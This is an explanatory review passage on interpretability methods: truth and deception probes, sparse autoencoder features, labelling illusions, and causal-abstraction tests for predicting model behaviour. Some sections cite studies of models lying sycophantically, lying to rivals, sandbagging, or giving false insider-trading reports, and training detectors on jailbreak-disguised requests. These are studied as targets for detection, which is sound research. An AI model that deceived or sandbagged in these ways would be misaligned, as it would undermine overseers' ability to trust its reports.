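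In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for truthfulness transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on statements that followed a request to act dishonestly had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

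The two-weight network from earlier shows how this can happen. Let the first activation be +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Let the second equal the first in history and its negative in mathematics. A history probe trained in the same way as that network ends with the coefficients (0.5, 0.5), and a mathematics probe ends with (0.5, −0.5). The two directions are perpendicular, and each probe gives every statement in the other subject a score of zero, which is no better than guessing. If the second activation were three times as large, each probe would score the other subject's false statements above its true ones. But the coefficients (1, 0) work in both subjects, and training one probe on both together would find them. So a failed transfer doesn't prove that the subjects have no feature in common.

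A probe that works on every subject doesn't prove that the network has a single truth feature. Suppose a network has one truth feature for history and a separate one for mathematics, and each is zero on the other subject. A probe that adds the two would work on both subjects. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their datasets, and it did almost as well as the specialised ones. They took this as a sign that perpendicular directions can be added together without interfering. Testing on a subject left out of the probe's training is more informative, because a sum of features specific to the other subjects wouldn't work there.

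Two probes can have a low cosine and still give nearly the same scores, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, where a probe's coefficients have almost no effect. For example, the probes (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have an ordinary cosine of 1/26, or about 0.04. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the other two have variances of 0.0001, the probes' scores are nearly the same. If we weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it, the cosine becomes about 0.998. Ying and colleagues found that a weighted cosine of this kind explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The low cosines in the earlier study are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Its results on left-out datasets are stronger evidence, but they concern a model's own mistakes, and a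 model that answers wrongly because it doesn't know the right answer may not represent its answer as false.

If a transferable direction exists, the practical problem is finding it without labelled examples of the new kind of lie. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and false reports about insider trading. They described the activations by their top 100 principal components (the main directions of variation) and asked which of these a probe should use.

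A search first chose components using labelled examples from the new dataset, while the probe's coefficients were still fitted to the role-playing data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new data. This shows that a good subset exists, but a monitor for unseen lies wouldn't have those labels. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all of them.

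Yoo and Skapars then gave a language model the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The language model described each contrast and rated how likely it was to carry over to other situations. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. On sandbagging it improved only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. These results come from one model and one training dataset, but they suggest that a reader who has never seen the new lies can recognise some of what transfers.

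### Readable but not used

These scores don't show that a model uses what the probe reads. Jayabahu took the direction found by the better probe and added it to the activations of the Gemma model that lied to every rival. Across the layers and strengths tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In another Gemma model, which was told to deceive rivals, the direction from the ally-trained probe changed the answers more, even though it was less accurate at identifying the truth.

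Ying and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while pushing along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The effects were small, and the test was crude because it made the same change to the activations for every input. It wouldn't reveal whether a model uses truth differently depending on the situation, as it could by giving true answers to allies and false ones to rivals.

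### What does a model believe while it plays a role?

A lie is usually a statement the speaker believes is false, so a lie detector needs a fact about what the model believes. Role-play makes it unclear what that fact would be. Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to place claims on a scale from 0 (typical false statements) to 1 (typical true ones). They tested claims that a historical character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in a light-carrying ether. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice made it speak convincingly in the role but moved these claims up by only 0.05. For comparison, they also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In that case, falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, and the model usually defended false claims when challenged.

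Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. In Gemma 3 27B, a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers reversed when they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples. So they added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data. The improved probe still reversed over a conversation in which the model's side claimed to be conscious, but only for questions about that topic. Its results on basic science questions changed little. Replaying a script written by a different model was enough to cause the reversal.

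Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues put the answer in the model's own reply. A model may represent both which claims are true in general and which answers suit the role it is playing, and a probe could read either. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for short factual questions. The researchers trained a truth probe on a model's first answer and then left the probe unchanged. After the user's next message, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

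Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate where we expect the model to know the facts, coherent when someone negates or rephrases a sentence, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. In role-play, different representations can best meet different conditions. When a model plays a flat-earther, a feature that still marks "the Earth is flat" as false may be the most accurate and uniform one, while a feature that follows the role has more effect on what the model says.

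Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, so by their definition the flat-earther is lying. Their reason is that a false claim can mislead readers whether or not it suits the character. Ying and colleagues do nearly the opposite with statements that follow a request to act dishonestly. They count the true ones as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that learned to detect factual truth perfectly from those labels would rank ordinary statements backwards, so the score of 0.28 may come partly from the labels. The direction that works on all their datasets can't simply track factual truth, since it has to rank a false statement as honest when the user has asked for one.

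The same probe on the same network can do well under one of these definitions and fail under the other. Engineers who want to keep false claims away from readers have good reason to adopt the first. Those who want to know whether a model is misleading its user may prefer the second, since a user who asks for a flat-earther's opinion and gets one hasn't been deceived.

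## Do features found without labels keep their meaning on new data?

To train a probe, researchers must choose a concept and label examples of it. A wrong choice can hide what the network encodes, as it did when researchers probed Othello networks for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to argue for finding features first and naming them afterwards. They also hoped to find features nobody had thought to look for. For example, they noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active when the language model Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word, although it can't forget words.

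But searching without labels can miss the right features. Templeton and colleagues cite a report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the network that researchers want to study. Its encoder turns a list of activations a into one number for each feature in its dictionary:

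fᵢ = [wᵢ · a + bᵢ]₊

Most of these numbers are zero, and together they form the sparse code. The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between a and â. The second is a penalty that favours sparse codes, and λ sets its strength.

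Suppose one activation measures how red a picture is and another how square, and a red square gives (3, 4). A dictionary with separate directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds this exactly with the code 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single "red square" direction, (0.6, 0.8), also rebuilds it exactly, with the code 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If red and square always occur together in the training data, the loss is therefore lower with the combined feature. On a blue square, (0, 4), an encoder with the weights (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the decoder returns (1.92, 2.56), which is partly red. The autoencoder has learned a shortcut that combines colour and shape, even though the network it describes represents them separately.

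Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the dictionaries' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The researchers call the training loss a proxy because they want features that people can understand, and they have no list of true features to compare with.

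### From the strongest examples to a label

A new dictionary feature is a direction without a label. Researchers usually label it by reading the inputs that activate it most, such as the top 20 texts. Because nobody can do this for millions of features, a language model often writes the labels. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, showed a model texts that activated a feature to different degrees and texts that didn't activate it, then asked it to describe the feature. The model used its description to predict the feature's response to other texts, and the team scored the description by the accuracy of those predictions.

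A feature's label is inferred from a limited set of examples, so more than one label can fit. Suppose the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly are all recipes for bread made with yeast. "Bread-making" and "yeast" describe them equally well. An article about brewing beer would separate the two labels, and so would a recipe for soda bread, which contains no yeast. If the texts used for scoring include neither, both labels can score highly.

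In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that had been automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms". The feature detected whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, so the label was too broad. Other labels were wrong even before the data changed. One feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

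Researchers can choose between possible labels for a feature by testing it on inputs that fit some labels but not others. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to a misspelled variable name in a short Python program. It wasn't specific to Python, because it responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages. It didn't respond to a spelling mistake in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general typo detector either. After finding that it also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, the researchers settled on the label "errors in code".

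A feature's specificity is whether the concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Reading the examples that activate a feature most strongly mainly tests specificity. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. The living-room feature failed on sensitivity.

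### The BERT illusion

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, research on individual neurons had already suggested that such labels may not hold on new data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were descriptions of events that began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

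For each of 25 neurons, the researchers collected the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four datasets. They mixed these sets with sets of ten random sentences, and two annotators independently looked for a pattern in each set. Both found one in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random ones. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets collected for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a direction had a special role in BERT. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

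Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this geometrically. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. Almost any direction will therefore pick out a group of similar sentences at the edge of each region, but the group will differ between datasets. Some directions kept a stable relation to the text. When the researchers paired neurons with common words, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

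### Text features that respond to pictures

The best evidence that dictionary features can keep their meaning on new data comes from the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text, but many features also responded to pictures of the same concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to photographs of it, and was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A feature for backdoors in software also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Some features responded to both abstract and concrete forms of a concept, such as general discussion of security vulnerabilities and code that contained one.

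The result is impressive because pictures are very unlike the text used to train these dictionaries. It is also evidence about Claude itself, because the encoder applies the same weights to every input and so can respond to a photograph of the bridge only if Claude's activations for the photograph resemble those for text about the bridge.

But Templeton and colleagues chose features that were easy to interpret and had to filter out others that responded to pictures in general, so the examples don't show how often features carry over to pictures. The researchers call these observations very preliminary and warn against inferring much from them. The work dates from May 2024, although they posted it to a preprint server in 2026.

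### Different dictionaries for the same network

If a network had one correct list of features and sparse autoencoders could find it, retraining an autoencoder should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

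By this standard, the dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

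Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was higher in autoencoders trained with the penalty described above than in the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee that its features can be reproduced.

Two dictionaries can describe the same activations in different but equally accurate ways, as with the red square, so this instability doesn't show that any particular feature changes its meaning on new data. But if one dictionary lacks a feature for deception, engineers can't conclude that the network has none, since another run might have found one.

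The text a dictionary is trained on also affects which features it finds. Kissane and colleagues, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), studied the direction in a small chat model's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Dictionaries trained on web text couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Dictionaries trained on chat data did better and contained more useful features for refusal.

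*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) gives a reason for caution about this test. Breaking a direction that researchers use to steer a model into features can be misleading, because the direction differs from the ordinary activations an autoencoder learns to rebuild. That may explain some of the poor result on web text, but not why chat data helped, since both kinds of dictionary were tested the same way.

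### Concepts that form curves

Dictionaries may disagree partly because a concept isn't a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts with many related values. The days of the week lay around a loop, and colours formed a curved surface. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

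A sparse autoencoder may break up such a shape because doing so can lower its sparsity penalty. Three directions 120° apart can rebuild any point on a circle of radius 1, with at most two active at once. A point halfway between two of them needs a coefficient of 1 for each, which gives a penalty of 2λ. With a feature that points straight at it, the penalty is only λ. If the dictionary has room, the loss is therefore lower with many features that each cover a small part of the circle. Another run may divide a continuous concept such as colour at different places.

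Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens. All five spread each shape over many overlapping features, although a small, fixed group would have been enough. The researchers call this dilution. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders had some features for the final digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. The examples that most strongly activate one of these features therefore show only part of how the network represents years.

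The researchers conclude that many negative findings about sparse autoencoders come from reading features as separate directions when the network's concepts form curved shapes. As a partial remedy, they grouped features that tend to be active together or exclude each other. The grouping recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider it an unreliable stopgap until someone develops a tool that looks for shapes directly.

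### Comparison with simple probes

Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on dictionary features often did worse on shifted data than logistic regression on the raw activations. Their study covered 113 classification tasks, eight of which had a shifted test set, with changes such as a new language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Many researchers had expected dictionary features to work better than ordinary probes under distribution shift, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up shortcuts.

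The researchers then asked a language model to rank the features by how relevant their labels were, and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on two shifted tasks by only 0.024 and 0.052, so irrelevant features were not the main problem. Features with suitable labels, like the one for living rooms, also failed to carry over to the new data.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some training requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and tested on different jailbreaks and datasets. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers using about 20 sparse autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. After these and similar results, the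 team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

The features did help the probe indirectly. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this shortcut before training the final probe. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders may be a weak way to act on concepts researchers already know, but a powerful way to find ones they don't.

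*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and also found that they carried over inconsistently from one subject to another. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature's inactivity on new kinds of picture can be misleading, because the feature gives few false alarms but may also miss many examples of its concept.

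### Is the tool or the network at fault?

When a dictionary feature fails on new data, the network may still encode the concept. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma's activations and found that they contained the information needed to recognise harmful requests. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar requests, so it caused part of the failure.

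Artificial data allow a more direct test because researchers know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar failure to the directions an autoencoder had learned. The training data contained some combinations of concepts, and the test used new combinations of the same concepts, much like the blue square. When the researchers supplied the true directions and computed the best sparse code separately for each input, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly. When they used the autoencoder's directions instead, the result was still poor, so a better encoder alone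 couldn't solve the problem. They have no complete remedy, since an older way of learning the directions worked on small problems but failed with many concepts. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, computing the code separately for each input with learned directions beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets tested.

Some failures have causes other than the tool. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a basic concept for the network, and may depend on how people chose to label the requests. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. The living-room case may be only a labelling mistake, because a network can have one feature for an English phrase and another for the thing it describes. Researchers could conclude that the network lacks a general concept of living rooms only if other methods, including probes trained on several languages,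 also failed to find one.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes autoencoders' poor results on out-of-distribution data to shortcuts they learn, and adds random masking during training to discourage those shortcuts. The resulting features worked better in classifiers, including on out-of-distribution data, but the reconstructions captured less of the variation in the activations.

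An autoencoder can also give some warning that its labels may not apply. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), unfamiliar inputs activated more features than familiar ones and often had larger reconstruction errors. Engineers could use either sign to flag an input for inspection, but they could not tell from either which labels were no longer accurate.

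## Can a network's internals predict what it does on unfamiliar inputs?

A feature's label can fit every familiar input and still be wrong for new ones. Engineers would like to detect such errors before they rely on the network. They can try to work out the procedure the network follows on familiar inputs, then check whether it follows the same procedure on new ones. They can also look for internal signs that correlate with good or bad behaviour, whether or not those signs help to cause it.

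### Matching a procedure to a network

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether a simple procedure describes what happens inside a network. Researchers write the procedure as a few steps and match each step's result to part of the network's activations. If the match is right, changing a step's result should affect the procedure's answer in the same way that changing the matching activations affects the network's answer. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces the step's result and the matching activations with those from a different input.

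*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested four procedures that Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, might use to follow a simple instruction: say yes if an item's price is between two amounts, and no otherwise. Alpaca might check the price against the lower bound and leave the rest to a final step, or check both bounds separately and combine the results. It could also check whether the price is within half the range's width of the midpoint, or treat the two bounds as a single unit and check whether the price falls inside.

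All four procedures give the right answer for every price and every range, so no distinguishing input exists. Interventions can still separate them. Suppose the base question asks whether $2.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00, and the source question asks whether $9.50 is between $4.00 and $9.00. The right answer to both is no. Each procedure predicts what will happen when one result from the source question replaces the corresponding result in the base question:

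| Procedure | Result copied from the source question | Predicted answer to the base question |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound | The price is above it | yes |
| Check both bounds separately | The price is above the lower one | yes |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | The midpoint is $6.50 | no |
| Handle the range as one unit | The range is $4.00 to $9.00 | no |

Under the midpoint procedure, $2.00 is $4.50 from the new midpoint, which is more than half the width of the base range ($2.50), so the answer should still be "no". Only a network that checks the lower bound should answer "yes" when two questions with the answer "no" are combined.

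In a real network, a result may be spread over many activations, so researchers look for a direction that carries it. Let b be the list of activations on the base question, s the list on the source question, and v a direction of length 1. The swap is

b′ = b + (v·s − v·b)v

where v·b measures how far b lies along v. The new list b′ has the source question's position along v and matches b in every perpendicular direction. If a result takes up several perpendicular directions, the researchers add one such term for each. They then calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts:

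accuracy = (swaps where network and procedure agree) / (all swaps)

Nobody knows in advance which directions to use, so Wu and colleagues searched for them by gradient descent. They adjusted a table of 16.8 million numbers until Alpaca's answers after swaps matched the procedure's as often as possible. For the two procedures that check bounds, accuracy reached at least 0.85, Alpaca's score on the ordinary task. For the other two it peaked at about 0.72, while random directions gave about 0.60. The match also persisted when they changed the inputs and instructions.

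This is good evidence against the midpoint and single-unit procedures. It is weaker evidence about what Alpaca does with unusual ranges, because the experiments only used ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower or wider ranges for there to be a reliable behaviour to explain.

### Swaps that use a silent connection

The search rewards any direction that produces the predicted answers, including directions that play no part in the network's normal work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes in a number x, computes the three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

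y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ contributes to it. The first activation varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

If the base input is 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and the source is 5, with activations (5, 0, 5), then swapping along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1, which is also 5. This second swap transfers variation in h₁ to h₂, which activates a connection that no real input uses. Both directions therefore appear to carry x perfectly when judged only by the output.

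Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. The model's choice depends on which of the two names comes first, and they searched for a direction that carries this information. They then measured how much a swap along that direction narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A result above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name after the swap.

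In one layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, swapping all the activations widened the gap by 8%, but swapping along a single direction narrowed it by 46.7%. The layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced its effect to 13.5%, although that part had no effect by itself. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, the same test only reduced the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, so that direction probably carries the information.

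The result may also explain why researchers could edit facts in language models by changing parts that didn't seem to store those facts. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a normally inactive connection.

Some of the people who developed the search method object to calling this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct direction may include some of that variation. They apply the removal test to h₃, which everyone accepts as the right direction in the three-unit network. The swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test flags h₃ too.

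That calculation keeps the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. If we restore it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the output is also 5 for the suspect direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network with either method. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the three activations can exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

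Wu and colleagues also note that swaps along the suspect GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so narrowing the gap by nearly half is substantial. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to control the network, because both directions in the toy example can control it. Someone who wants to predict the network's answers to new inputs needs to know which connections it will use to process them.

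### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without silent connections, more than one procedure can pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

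The network is so small that the researchers could list its possible subnetworks and run each one alone. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. Each of these had, on average, 536 consistent ways to read its units as logical steps such as "and" and "or", making about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for matching activations. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

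The median number of explanations for a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

"Exclusive or" has only four basic inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Richer tasks may narrow the choice. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large language models but think someone has to show that it does. Interventions can still rule out procedures, as they did with Alpaca and the midpoint, but even when one procedure matches perfectly, another might match just as well.

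### When any mapping is allowed

The searches described so far look for directions, which assumes that a network encodes each result linearly. Some concepts don't fit, such as the days of the week, which Bhalla and colleagues found arranged in a loop. Researchers could allow more complicated mappings between activations and the steps of a procedure. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any procedure that solves a task matches any network that solves it. A match would then not show which procedure the network uses.

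The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so each layer contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can use that information to compute what the procedure would do after a swap, then select activations that produce the corresponding answer. In that case, the mapping is performing the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

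This also happened in practice, even in networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the task of naming a recipient. Their procedure had one intermediate step, determining whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. With a flexible mapping, the swaps matched this procedure 100% of the time in models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's progress.

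That result favours linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. A linear mapping sometimes did better than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. Choosing between linear and nonlinear mappings is similar to choosing between simple and complicated probes.

Testing a mapping on new inputs provides a partial check. A flexible mapping failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. Their theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on other inputs. A match that holds when the names, wording or language change is therefore much better evidence than one tested only on the kind of input used to find it.

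### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A network that answers familiar questions correctly by following a known procedure may get an unfamiliar one wrong when a step of that procedure fails. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to predict which answers from the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct. The five tasks were answering the price question, identifying the recipient's name, recalling facts (the RAVEL dataset), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and following an instruction (UnlearnHP).

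For each task, they made two kinds of unfamiliar input by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. They replaced dollars with lira, added spelling mistakes, translated names or rephrased the question. The model's accuracy fell each time. For example, it fell from 96% to 91% with lira, and from 98% to 71% when they rephrased the name task.

Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies a step's result from the new question into familiar questions. Suppose the new question asks whether 5 lira is between 3 and 8 lira. If the model has checked the lower bound properly, its activations should contain the result "above the lower bound". The researchers copy the matching part of the activations into dollar questions where the price is too low. Each of those answers should change to yes. The score is the share of k such swaps that give the answer the procedure predicts,

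score = (1/k) · (number of swaps with the predicted answer)

and a high score means that the model's own answer to the lira question is probably right. When the procedure has several steps, the researchers check each one separately.

The second method, *value probing*, takes less computation. The researchers train a linear probe on familiar questions to read the step's result from the matching activations. On a new question, they measure the probe's confidence in its most likely reading. The researchers expect a mistake if the activations fall between "above" and "below", or far from both.

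They compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations chosen without knowledge of the procedure, such as those at the prompt's last word. The table shows AUC-ROC, the same measure as the AUROC used for lie detectors, for six of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input. The confidence column gives the best result from four versions of that method, and the simulation column gives the better result from two.

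| Change to the input | Model's confidence | Probe at the last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in a different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names task in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
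| Instruction task with rephrased prompts | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. On familiar questions, the ordinary probe at the last word often did as well as any other method. Many features predicted correct answers on those questions, but only a few still did after the change, and most of those affected the model's answers.

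Some parts of the early layers strongly influenced the answer in swap tests but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early results easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so finding them intact is weak evidence about the later steps.

The method works only if someone has already found the procedure, and each prediction requires running the model on the new question and then many more times on the familiar ones. Engineers can use it to get a warning about a particular answer, but not to predict how the model will handle a kind of question that nobody has asked it yet.

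### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li and colleagues attempted that kind of advance prediction with their 270 small transformers. The transformers had to label strings of brackets, and the training strings fitted two different rules. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string with n symbols. The *counting rule* says yes if

o(n) = c(n)

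The *nesting rule* also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point along the way:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()))` | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | yes | no | no |

Half the training strings satisfied both the nesting rule and the counting rule, and half satisfied neither. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network that follows the nesting rule should reject all of them, and one that follows the counting rule should accept them all.

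The researchers trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. An attention head is a component that sets how much each position in the string contributes to a later calculation. They trained 15 networks for each combination, varying the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every network labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

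The networks formed clusters based on how they classified the unfamiliar strings. One cluster followed the counting rule, and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A third accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one. The networks in this third cluster can't have used that first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the familiar negative examples.

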